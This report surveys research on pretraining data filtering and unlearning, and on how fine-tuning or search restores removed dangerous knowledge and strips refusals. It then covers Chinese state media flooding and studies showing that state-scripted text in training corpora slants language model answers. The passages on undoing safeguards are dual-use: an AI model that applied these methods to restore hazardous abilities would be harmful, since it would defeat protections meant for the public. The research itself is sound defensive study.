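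Glarou and Jaggi then combined the filter with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with the filter alone, though still only 0.010 per cent of pretraining. Suppression added about 2 per cent to the training compute. It worked better in larger models, and only tripled the number of tokens needed by the smallest, which had 113 million weights.

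Two other teams measured relearning in different settings. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million weights on the rest. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of a protein instead of missing words. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms from the training data.

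| What the developers removed | Pretraining tokens | Measure of recovery | Tokens to relearn | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, from Wikipedia | 3.7 billion | Error on biology articles | 85–92 million | 2.3–2.5% |
| Viral proteins | 315 billion | Error on viral proteins | up to 1.4 billion | up to 0.44% |
| Dangerous biology | 550 billion | Multiple-choice questions | 305 million when the test ended | 0.055% |
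| Medicine, with suppression added | 20.6 billion | Error on medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| Medicine, filter only | 20.6 billion | Error on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

In the range for Wikipedia, the lower figure comes from a filter that removed only biology, and the higher figure from one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and articles about the earth and environment.

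### Why the results differ so much

The largest share in the table is nearly 5,000 times the smallest. Some filters are better than others, but differences in how researchers measure recovery probably account for much of the gap.

Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, with no further training on research papers. The filtered model was trained on 0.10 million tokens of research papers to match it at predicting such papers, and probably learned more about how medical researchers write than about medicine. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested their models on Wikipedia articles, so their unfiltered model already knew the style, and the filtered model had to catch up on content. That took at least 85 million tokens, more than 60 per cent of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology it had missed.

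Some of Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. They kept training their two largest suppressed models long after these had matched the unfiltered ones on medical papers, until this training amounted to 0.08 per cent of pretraining. The suppressed models were still worse at predicting the right answers to medical questions than models that had undergone only data filtering. A model can evidently get good at imitating a field's papers before it can answer questions about the field.

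An assessor can check for this by giving the unfiltered model the same extra training before comparing the two. Maiwald and colleagues did something similar. They took an unfiltered model, a restored model that had caught up with it, and a filtered model that had not been restored, and trained all three further on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. They then compared how well each model's predictions correlated with measurements on viral proteins the models hadn't trained on. The restored model's correlation was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the unrestored model's was 0.063 lower. The restored model had therefore recovered, at least on the tasks they measured.

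Even for one model, the compute needed to restore an ability depends on the task. With a model of 3 billion weights, Maiwald and colleagues needed 14 to 24 billion billion operations to restore its ability to predict viral proteins, but only 5 to 7 billion billion to restore its ability to predict the effects of mutations. Neither task measures whether the model could help someone cause harm, and the researchers know of no benchmark that connects performance on these tasks to that risk for models of this kind.

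How hard it is to restore what a filter removed also depends on the kind of material. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, because a model can get it only from a small number of documents. A tendency to insult people or go along with bad requests doesn't require any particular fact, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. If they are right, filtering might durably remove knowledge of virology but not rudeness.

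### Bigger models and fixed budgets

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models catch up after a smaller share of their pretraining, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. Both could be right, because only Maiwald and colleagues kept the amount of pretraining constant, at 315 billion tokens for every model. Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more text, so the share would have fallen even if the number of tokens needed to relearn medicine had stayed the same.

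In Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up fell only slightly between the smallest model and the largest, from 0.13 to 0.10 million. As a share of pretraining tokens, it fell by more than nine tenths, from 0.006 to 0.0005 per cent. Fine-tuning the largest model therefore takes almost as much text as fine-tuning the smallest, and more computing, because each token takes more computation in a larger model. The shares alone would make the filter look far weaker in the largest model.

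Larger models cost more to restore in tests by Maiwald and colleagues, who had expected them to cost less because larger models learn more from each token. Filtering also leaves a larger model further behind its unfiltered counterpart, and this bigger gap outweighed the faster learning. At the prices the researchers assume, restoring a model with 650 million weights costs about $15, and restoring one with 3 billion weights costs between $47 and $79.

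Another way to run the test is to fix the budget and measure how much the model recovers. Roland and colleagues gave every filtered model about 0.5 million tokens of the missing subjects, and the larger models regained less of what they lacked. That budget is a smaller fraction of training for a larger model, which limits how much the result should reassure developers of large models. Roland and colleagues say they chose it to represent someone with limited means, and they expect at least a partial recovery with much more text or compute.

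### Removing knowledge before or after it is learned

If pretraining a model again is too expensive, a developer can try to remove a subject from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when it processes text about that subject, while trying to leave its response to other text unchanged. Another method, circuit breaking, adds a small set of weights that divert the internal activity that harmful text would normally produce.

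In most comparisons filtering lasts longer, though by how much varies:

- Shilov and colleagues found that a model treated with RMU relearned biology after 13 million tokens, against at least 85 million for a filtered one.
- For Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering required only 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times.
- O'Brien and colleagues put the advantage of their filter over earlier post-training methods at more than a factor of ten.

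Token removal beat document filtering by a factor of more than 200 on compute slowdown (7,000 against 30), but by a factor of only about 9 on relearning (13 against 1.5). Token removal is better on both measures, but someone who had seen only the slowdowns would badly overestimate how much extra protection it gives to a model whose weights are public.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU on top of the filter, so their figures don't contradict these results. Their model with both needed 0.15 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for the one that was only filtered. This shows that unlearning adds a little to document filtering, but not that unlearning could replace filtering.

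Unlearned models often score worse on the removed material than filtered models do, until someone starts training them. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a model treated with RMU began with about three times the error of one trained with token removal, then improved steeply within a couple of steps. One version of Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method produced very large errors on medical text at the end of pretraining, but almost all of the extra error vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning. A test score at release is therefore a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last.

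Harmless fine-tuning can also undo unlearning by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, because they could not learn the subject from the new text. For a developer who expects thousands of harmless users to adapt a model, surviving this kind of fine-tuning may matter more than resisting a determined attacker.

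Training a model to refuse removes even less, because the knowledge stays in the model. Undoing a refusal changes the model's behaviour without having to teach it anything again. Maiwald and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, at negligible cost, restored an ability that post-training safeguards had suppressed. A hosted service can add to the protection refusals give by withholding the weights and monitoring what people ask, but these extra safeguards are lost once the weights are public.

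Developers can combine filtering with refusal training, but how well this works depends on the kind of filter. Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But their token-filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could hardly teach them to discuss one and decline the other.

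### Giving the model the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a filtered model can use text it is given. They had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of specialised biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The researchers tested their models on each question both "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with it. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book version.

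Circuit breaking did better on the open-book test. Models trained with it failed to answer correctly even when given the abstract, whether or not their training data had also been filtered. This makes it a useful addition to a filter, at least until someone fine-tunes the model. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test.

The open-book result matters most for models that can search the web, because the search tool supplies the passage. Filtering then delays the model by at most the time the tool takes to find the right page. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search could read the page without the model, so the model may add little. This argument holds for a single fact on a single page, but it is less convincing for a model that reads dozens of papers, identifies where they disagree and explains the result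 to someone who couldn't have followed any of them.

The open-book test can't show whether a filtered model with a search tool is as useful as an unfiltered one, because the abstract always contained the answer and the models only had to read it. Researchers could test this by giving people a demanding but harmless task in a filtered subject, such as interpreting a set of medical studies. One group would use search alone, another would use search and a filtered model, and a third would use search and an unfiltered model. If the two groups with models did equally well, the filter would have made no difference for people who can search.

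Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples in its search results, which would reverse the trend of filtering becoming more effective as models grow. They add that a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject as it goes will write down a lot of reasoning, which gives a monitor more to examine. But this helps only if the model reasons in writing and the developer is running the model and can watch.

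A company that hosts its own model can make use of the open-book result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connecting it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get good answers from the same filtered model that everyone else uses. The company would also have to control the model's web search, or anyone could use it to look up the dual-use knowledge that is public.

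### Who pays, and for what

Computing is the cheapest part of restoring a subject. From O'Brien and colleagues' running times, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those 10,000-step runs costs about $50. At the prices they use for their own models, Glarou and Jaggi's 2.09 million tokens would cost about four cents, and the 0.10 million tokens for the filter alone would cost a fraction of a cent. A 20-fold increase achieves little when the starting cost is that low. These models are small, and a large one would cost more, but anyone able to run a large model already has access to a lot of computing power.

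Skill can be a larger obstacle, though not for everyone. Maiwald and colleagues note that some of the people a developer worries about may not know how to fine-tune a language model. But O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise for thousands more. If so, most of the difficulty is in getting set up to fine-tune at all, and a safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps is not 100 times as hard to undo as one that lasts 100.

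Data may be the main obstacle. The specialised papers O'Brien and colleagues used and the accompanying test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, about 4,000 times the estimated price of a run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good collection for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their relatively harmless substitute. Data for viral proteins is much easier to get, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of data out of their estimate, and conclude that developers may also need to control access to the data or the models.

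The same filter can be a serious barrier in one field and a trivial one in another, depending on what people have already published. Most relearning tests obscure this difference because the researchers start with a good collection of text. The tests measure the effort of retraining the model but leave out the harder work of collecting that text.

People the developer never meant to stop also face these difficulties. A hospital that wants to add virology to a filtered open model has to find the text and the expertise just as an attacker would, although the hospital can probably get the text more easily. The developer can restore the subject far more easily than an outsider can, because it still has the documents it removed and the equipment it trained on.

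With an open model, the difficulty of restoring what was filtered may not last either. Each person who crosses the Firewall has to keep paying for a VPN, but a filtered model needs to be restored only once if the person who does it publishes the result for others to download. How easily people can get around the filter then depends on whether anyone with the data and skill is willing to share. When a company keeps the weights private, outsiders can't restore the model unless someone steals the weights or the company offers fine-tuning.

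O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a collection of text affects what a model learns from it. Researchers could study this safely in medicine by fine-tuning copies of one filtered model on collections that cost different amounts to assemble, from a few general articles to an expert's selection, and measuring how much of the lost ability each restored. If the cheap collections did nearly as well as the expensive ones, data would be a much weaker barrier than the $200,000 figure suggests.

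## Measuring what flooding does to readers

Flooding, the third method in Roberts's scheme, can affect a reader in two ways. It can distract her, so that she spends the evening on posts about war heroes and never gets to the news of a riot. This works if she stops reading about the riot, whatever she thinks of it. Flooding can also make one account the easiest to find, so that when she looks up the riot, the first ten articles all give the official version. In that case, it works if she reads that version and looks no further.

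Researchers know far more about how the Chinese government produces this material than about what it does to readers.

### The emails from Zhanggong

Chinese internet users often accuse each other of belonging to the "50-cent party", people who supposedly earn half a yuan (about $0.08) for each post they write for the government. Journalists and most academics believed its members argued with the government's critics, but nobody had a confirmed set of their posts. Then, in December 2014, an anonymous blogger published the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. In many of the emails, people sent copies of their posts to show they had finished their assignments.

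In their 2017 study, King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from these emails. More than 200 government offices, including a tax bureau and the district court, produced 99.3 per cent of them. The researchers found no sign that anyone was paid per post or that software wrote any of the posts. They suspect the work was part of the writers' government jobs.

They sorted the posts into five categories. "Cheerleading" covers patriotism, inspirational slogans and tributes to heroes. The others are uncontroversial praise or suggestions, factual reports on government programmes, argument about disputed issues, and taunting of foreign countries. In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, they found no argument or taunting.

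### From one district to a hundred counties

Officials might have sent in only the posts most likely to please the propaganda office. To check, King and colleagues found 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails and estimated the topics of all 167,977 posts from those accounts.

King and colleagues also needed a way to recognise government accounts that weren't in the leak. Some of the known accounts were officials' personal ones, with government posts scattered among family news and funny videos. Others posted almost nothing except government material and advertisements. The researchers found that they could identify this second kind by looking for accounts that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a post from the local government's Weibo page. These criteria don't depend on what an account's posts say, so the researchers could use them to find accounts and then study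 the content.

King and colleagues used the rules to identify 829 more accounts in Zhanggong. They then applied the same rules in 100 other counties, chosen at random from 1,338 that had a similar propaganda department. For comparison, they classified 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party.

| Posts | Cheerleading | Uncontroversial praise or suggestions | Factual reports | Argument or taunting |
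|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied in the leaked emails | 80% | 14% | very few | almost none |
| All posts by accounts in the emails | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| Accounts the rules found in Zhanggong | 57% | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| Accounts in 100 other counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 8% |
| Posts by accused users | 5% | 22% | 8% | 65% |

Officials do seem to have reported their most cheerful work, but argument is rare in all four sets of government posts. Users who accuse others of working for the government are apparently picking out people who argue, which few government writers do.

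The two rules could miss officials who argue with dissidents elsewhere, because they only identify accounts that interact with a local government's page. Among the leaked accounts, those that didn't fit the rules argued or taunted about twice as often as those that did, but still in a small share of posts (11 per cent, against 5 per cent).

King and colleagues also posed as ordinary users and sent the account holders private messages. Each message praised a comment and asked whether its writer had experience of "public opinion guidance" or online commenting, which are the government's own terms. Among holders of accounts the rules had identified, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent for accounts from the leaked emails and 19 per cent for a random sample of other users. The first two figures are so close that nearly all the identified accounts could belong to government writers.

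This check is less precise than it looks, because only 6.5 per cent of people replied and the researchers kept the sample size secret to protect them. If a larger survey had found 50 per cent instead of 59, the share of real government writers would be

(50 − 19) ÷ (57 − 19) = 0.82

or about four in five.

Zhanggong may be unusual. Its officials have many local martyrs to praise because it belonged to a Communist base that Mao Zedong and others established in 1931. King and colleagues' best reply is that cheerleading was at least as common in the other counties. They accept that the police and the Communist Youth League may run separate operations with different content.

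They also treat an editorial in the state-owned *Global Times* as tacit confirmation, because it summarised their findings and disputed none of them. This is weak support, since a newspaper can leave a claim unchallenged without agreeing with it. The editorial also implied that the researchers had confused official posts with those of unauthorised groups.

### How many posts the government writes

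The estimate of 448 million posts a year comes from scaling up the Zhanggong figures in four steps:

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from one year. They name 202 of the 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that fit the two rules, so King and colleagues multiplied by 1,031 ÷ 202 to get about 154,000 posts for the district.
2. They assumed that 62 per cent of Zhanggong's residents used the internet, the national rate for towns and cities. This gives 0.531 posts per internet user.
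3. They applied that rate to Jiangxi province and got 10.65 million posts.
4. They divided this by the number of internet users in Jiangxi and multiplied by the 618 million in China.

The third step implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, but the fourth uses 14.7 million. Using the same number in both steps gives a total of 0.531 × 618 million, or about 328 million posts. The higher total of 448 million could still be right if internet use in Zhanggong was also about a quarter lower than King and colleagues assumed. The evidence therefore supports a figure in the hundreds of millions, but not 448 million specifically.

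King and colleagues also write that about 1 in 178 posts on commercial social media comes from the government. They count all 448 million government posts, though they estimate that more than half of these appear on government websites. The other 212 million are about 1 in 377 of the roughly 80 billion posts on commercial sites. A reader would hardly notice so few if they were spread evenly over the year.

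### Posts that arrive together

The posts came in bursts. The largest, of more than 18,000 posts, came around Qingming, the spring festival when families honour their dead. Those posts praised people who had died for China. Smaller bursts accompanied political meetings.

The clearest case of distraction followed riots in Shanshan, in the far western region of Xinjiang, in 2013. At 5.30 p.m. the Zhanggong office circulated three popular posts about Xinjiang and identified the riots as terrorism. By 8 p.m. it was reporting to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi's slogan, the "China Dream". Another 3,500 posts, on topics such as good governance, immediately followed a railway explosion in Urumqi in 2014.

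A burst like this can change what readers see without changing the balance of opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users of a local forum write 100 posts in an evening, 60 of them about a riot. If officials add 300 posts about economic growth, the riot's share falls from 60 to 15 per cent, but the proportion of riot posts that are angry stays the same. King and colleagues think this suits the leadership, which can still use complaints to judge local officials. They add that changing the subject often ends an argument that replying to the critic would tend to prolong.

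The timing of the posts is weaker evidence that they were meant to distract than their content is that they avoided argument. The bursts after Shanshan and Urumqi make up only about a tenth of the leaked posts, while the Qingming burst makes up about 40 per cent. Praising the dead is on topic at Qingming. King and colleagues point out that the festival has been an occasion for protest and that the authorities had ordered local governments to be vigilant. But officials told only to mark the holiday would have written much the same posts, and the researchers accept that some of this activity may be routine propaganda.

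There is better evidence that the work is coordinated from above. In February 2014 Xi led a meeting and urged officials there to improve their guidance of online opinion. Government writers in Zhanggong created 156 social media accounts that month, compared with a monthly average of 7.7.

### Tracing news to a script

Newspapers are better placed to make one account the easiest to find, since readers go to them for news. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often Chinese newspapers print articles written by the government.

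According to SCCEI, the researchers searched 46 newspapers for groups of nearly identical articles published on the same day, and treated a group as scripted if it appeared in at least ten papers. Papers also share articles by choice, but weather reports and football stories rarely appeared in so many at once. To check that the groups reflected orders, the researchers compared them with more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. The method would miss scripts printed in fewer than ten papers, and could mistakenly include articles that many editors chose freely.

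Waight, Yuan and colleagues found that on 90 per cent of days between 2012 and 2022, the vast majority of Party newspapers carried some scripted material. The scripted share of front pages rose from 5 per cent to about 20 per cent, and papers changed the wording less and less. On particularly sensitive days, up to 30 per cent of articles in major newspapers were scripted, a lower peak than in SCCEI's summary. According to SCCEI, about 41 per cent of articles on diplomacy were scripted, compared with only 4 per cent of those on everyday matters such as people's livelihoods.

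In the newspaper data, scripting peaks during the annual session of the national legislature and the Party congresses held every five years. This timing matches what Roberts told the US commission in 2017, that newspapers receive instructions to coordinate their articles during major meetings and sensitive periods to crowd out other views. One of the leaked directives she cites concerns a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body.

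In a crisis, scripted articles can dominate the news even when there are few of them. Across 708 newspapers, fewer than 50 articles a day mentioned the new coronavirus before the Wuhan lockdown of January 2020, and nearly all of them were scripted. Readers had little else to read about the virus, probably because editors were afraid to publish their own reporting or had been told not to. Coverage later rose to between 10,000 and 15,000 articles a day.

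Reprinting rules also spread official wording. In August 2025 China's internet regulator published a list of 1,456 government-run outlets whose news other websites may legally republish, according to the China Media Project (2025). A reader who checks a story on five websites may therefore find the same article on all of them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same scripts in text used to train language models.

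### Whether any of it works

All of this is strong evidence that the government floods the internet and the press, but it doesn't show that readers think or behave differently as a result. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, quote the Party's ambition to "occupy the battlefield of online public opinion" on every major network. Counting posts can show how much of the content on these networks comes from the Party, but not whether anyone pays attention to it.

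King and colleagues say they can't measure how distracting the posts are. They argue that people have limited attention, so a large burst of posts must distract at least some readers. In her interview with Farrell, Roberts applies her argument about impatient readers to flooding as well as friction. The evidence from slow websites and deleted posts supports her argument about friction, but flooding may work less well, because a reader can scroll past a slogan more easily than she can recover a deleted post. About half of the government's posts are also on government websites, where they may reach few people who were looking for news of a riot.

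There are some signs that flooding fails. After the *Global Times* defended "public opinion guidance", King and colleagues classified the reactions. Among comments that took a side, 82 per cent on the newspaper's own site were supportive, but on Weibo only 30 per cent were supportive and 63 per cent were critical. People who respond to an editorial aren't typical users, but years of official posts had evidently not won over the Weibo commenters. In early 2020, Baidu searches about the coronavirus rose while independent reporting lagged behind, so the authorities had limited what people could find without making them lose interest.

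State media can persuade people in some circumstances. *Changing predictive asymmetry*, a study of news about China's birth policies, cites research by Zhang and Yuan which found that households with access to mass media complied more with family planning rules in the 1980s. But those households had few other sources of news, and officials enforced the rules, so the finding doesn't show what happens when a government adds more official material to an internet full of alternatives.

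Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing can't isolate the effect of flooding either. Students who began reading foreign news came to trust the government less, which suggests that their usual news had affected their beliefs. But that news was the product of blocking, deletion and fear as well as flooding.

An experiment could separate distraction from persuasion. Researchers could show people a feed with ten posts about a local accident and randomly add nothing, 30 cheerful posts about something else, or 30 posts giving the official account of the accident. If the cheerful posts distract people, they should open fewer posts about the accident and remember less about it, but those who do read about it should not blame the officials any less. If the official posts persuade people, they should keep opening posts about the accident but blame the officials less. King and colleagues suggest experiments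 of this kind.

### Signs an observer can check

An outsider can look for flooding without a leaked archive. One sign is a burst of posts or articles, but real news causes bursts too, so an observer should also check who is posting. Many new accounts with hardly any followers, all interacting with the same government page, would be suspicious.

Another sign is shared wording, which software can detect by searching for long runs of identical words in articles that different outlets published on the same day. This worked for newspaper scripts, but it would probably have missed much of the Zhanggong material, because individual officials wrote those posts. It also can't show whether an outlet was ordered to print an article or a website chose to copy it from the approved list, unless the observer has directives to compare.

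Another clue is how many posts in a burst mention the event that came just before it. Posts about economic development after the Shanshan riots, for example, had nothing to do with the news. An observer should also compare the burst with the same dates in other years, since scheduled events such as holidays and Party meetings can produce cheerful posts too.

Different combinations of these signs suggest different aims. A burst of posts on unrelated subjects suggests an attempt to distract readers, even if no two posts share a sentence, whereas many nearly identical articles published in a burst about the event itself suggest an attempt to make one account the easiest to find.

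Language models are making shared wording a less reliable sign of a common script. *Generative propaganda* examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and was part of a Russian influence campaign. The site took most of its articles from other media and used AI to rewrite some of them. A search for identical phrases could miss a script that each newspaper had rewritten this way. An observer would have to compare the articles' publication dates and the facts they include and omit.

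## Checking what flooding does to a training corpus

A person can skip an official article, but a language model in pretraining is trained on every copy in the corpus. Repetition that bores a newspaper reader might therefore strongly influence a model. Waight and colleagues investigated this in six studies, which *Nature* published together in May 2026. The first five are mostly about China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

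Two members of the team, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, raised the idea in 2021 in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*. They trained software separately on Baidu Baike, a censored online Chinese encyclopedia, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which is not censored. The two versions associated ideas such as democracy and freedom with quite different adjectives. The 2021 study was mainly about text that censorship keeps out of training data, while the 2026 studies are mainly about text the government adds.

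### Official wording on ordinary web pages

Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 620,000 articles that the government had scripted or selected. Roughly two thirds of those articles were scripted newspaper articles from the team's earlier research. The rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and carries approved news.

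To find shared wording, they split each document into overlapping runs of five words. If no run occurs twice in the same document, their measure comes to

similarity = shared runs ÷ √(runs in the page × runs in the article)

They counted a page as a match if it scored at least 0.2. For example, a page of 900 runs that shares 120 of them with an article of 400 runs scores 120 ÷ 600, or 0.2. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought 86 per cent of them involved copying, and the other thought 95 per cent did. The method can miss scripts on very long pages, because even a page that contains a whole article scores below 0.2 if it is more than 25 times as long as the article.

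About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about this rate. The rate for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions ranged from 3.3 per cent to 24 per cent, the highest being for those that mentioned full meetings of the Party's Central Committee. The overall figure therefore greatly understates how common official wording is in training documents about Chinese politics.

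*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article for general readers in Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia in a typical corpus. For Wikipedia, that figure counts only pages from its own site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text the same way it searched for the scripts, 0.13 per cent of documents matched, which makes official wording about 12 times as common as Wikipedia's. The second comparison is fairer because other sites copy Wikipedia, and removing duplicates from a corpus may delete the original and keep a copy.

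Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches together supplied about 21,000 documents, less than 1 per cent of the total. They included the sites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading novels. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, described this recirculation to Princeton SPIA (2026) as "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages".

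The researchers suggest two ways official wording could reach the corpus. The crawler copies sites that have to carry official scripts, and standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering each use. They think the second is probably more common. Most of the 3.1 million matching documents shared only some passages with an official article, so it would be wrong to call them all propaganda.

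### Phrases that models can recite

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in finished models. A model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data, especially text that appeared there many times. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether each model could supply the rest.

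The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. The comparison was demanding because many of the ordinary phrases the team published as examples are disclaimers that Chinese websites copy from one another. The team also estimated that the official phrases were harder to guess from general knowledge of the language.

The team counted a completion as a match if changing fewer than about 40 per cent of its characters would turn it into the original. One completion that passed said countries hoped to keep their "unique culture", while the original said they hoped to keep their independence. Slogans also appear on many kinds of pages, so a model that recites one may not have been trained on the newspaper that printed it. As a stricter test, the researchers tried randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely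 printed scripts, and the models recited some of those too.

### Adding scripted news to a model

None of this shows that official text changes a model's answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They used the version with 13 billion weights and gave separate copies up to 64,000 documents from one of three collections:

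- scripted news
- other news from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted articles in topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length

The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, used the same English examples to teach every copy to answer questions, and then asked the copies 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2 and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the retrained model's answer about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, it picked that model's answer almost 80 per cent of the time.

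All three collections made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, and so did the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The model trained on other state-controlled news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy. The two news collections covered similar events, so subject matter can't explain the difference between them.

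The 80 per cent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, because a slightly warmer answer counts the same as a reversal. The experiment probably also exaggerates what happens in commercial training. Models tend to be affected most by the text they see last, and here the scripted news came after everything except the question-answering examples. It also made up all of the added text, whereas in CulturaX it is a small share of the Chinese documents and a smaller share of the whole corpus. The team got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but they present the experiment only as evidence that scripted news can have this effect.

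Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese official text in this way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government when people ask in Chinese. Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese version as more favourable 75 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about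 China, they chose it 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

The team then had language models judge a larger set of answers. These judges rated the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 73 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for the more capable GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the researchers saw no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

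Alternatively, people who write in Chinese may like China more than people who write in English do, even without official news. That would explain warmer answers about China, but less easily explain warmer answers about North Korea. Even so, comparing languages can't separate the effect of official text from the effects of other Chinese writing and self-censorship.

The gap also appeared with questions from real users. The researchers took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They also sorted a sample of political conversations by purpose. Users asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, in half of them, and asked for information or an opinion in 30 per cent. Most people who receive a slanted answer may therefore not have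 been looking for a political view.

For the sixth study, the team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their official language, so that one government controls, or could control, much of the news available in that language. They asked models roughly 134 questions per country in both that language and English. In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to those in power when answering in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages, or slightly less favourable in the local one.

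The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, so answers in these languages aren't simply more favorable to governments in general. The result supports the idea that media control affects models but, like Chen and Yang's experiment with students, it can't separate the effect of flooding from the effects of deletion and fear.

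Waight and colleagues also ran a smaller study of vaccine schedules, which health authorities publish and other sites repeat. They found that official wording could influence models even when it wasn't political. They expect the influence to be strongest where an institution produces a lot of text, words its main points consistently, and writes in a language that is used mostly in one country and has little other text in the corpus.

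### What the researchers couldn't test, and newer models

Waight and colleagues describe two main limits of their evidence. Their two collections contain only part of what the Chinese government coordinates, so the match rates are probably too low. And nobody has trained a commercial model without state-influenced text to see how its answers would differ. Each of the six studies has other possible explanations, so the researchers base their argument on all six together. They have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though they expect some to try.

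By the time the paper appeared, companies had replaced most of the models in it, so the team repeated several of the tests on newer ones and put the results on a website. The site's *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the relationship with press freedom also held. Unlike the original studies, these tests left out questions a model refused to answer.

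*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models also recited more of the official phrases, but the method had changed. The researchers now looked for the missing words anywhere in the response instead of only at the start, and let newer models write up to four times as much as the old ones. They also told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it. Each of these changes makes a match more likely, so the increase may not be entirely due to the models.

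### State media from 136 countries

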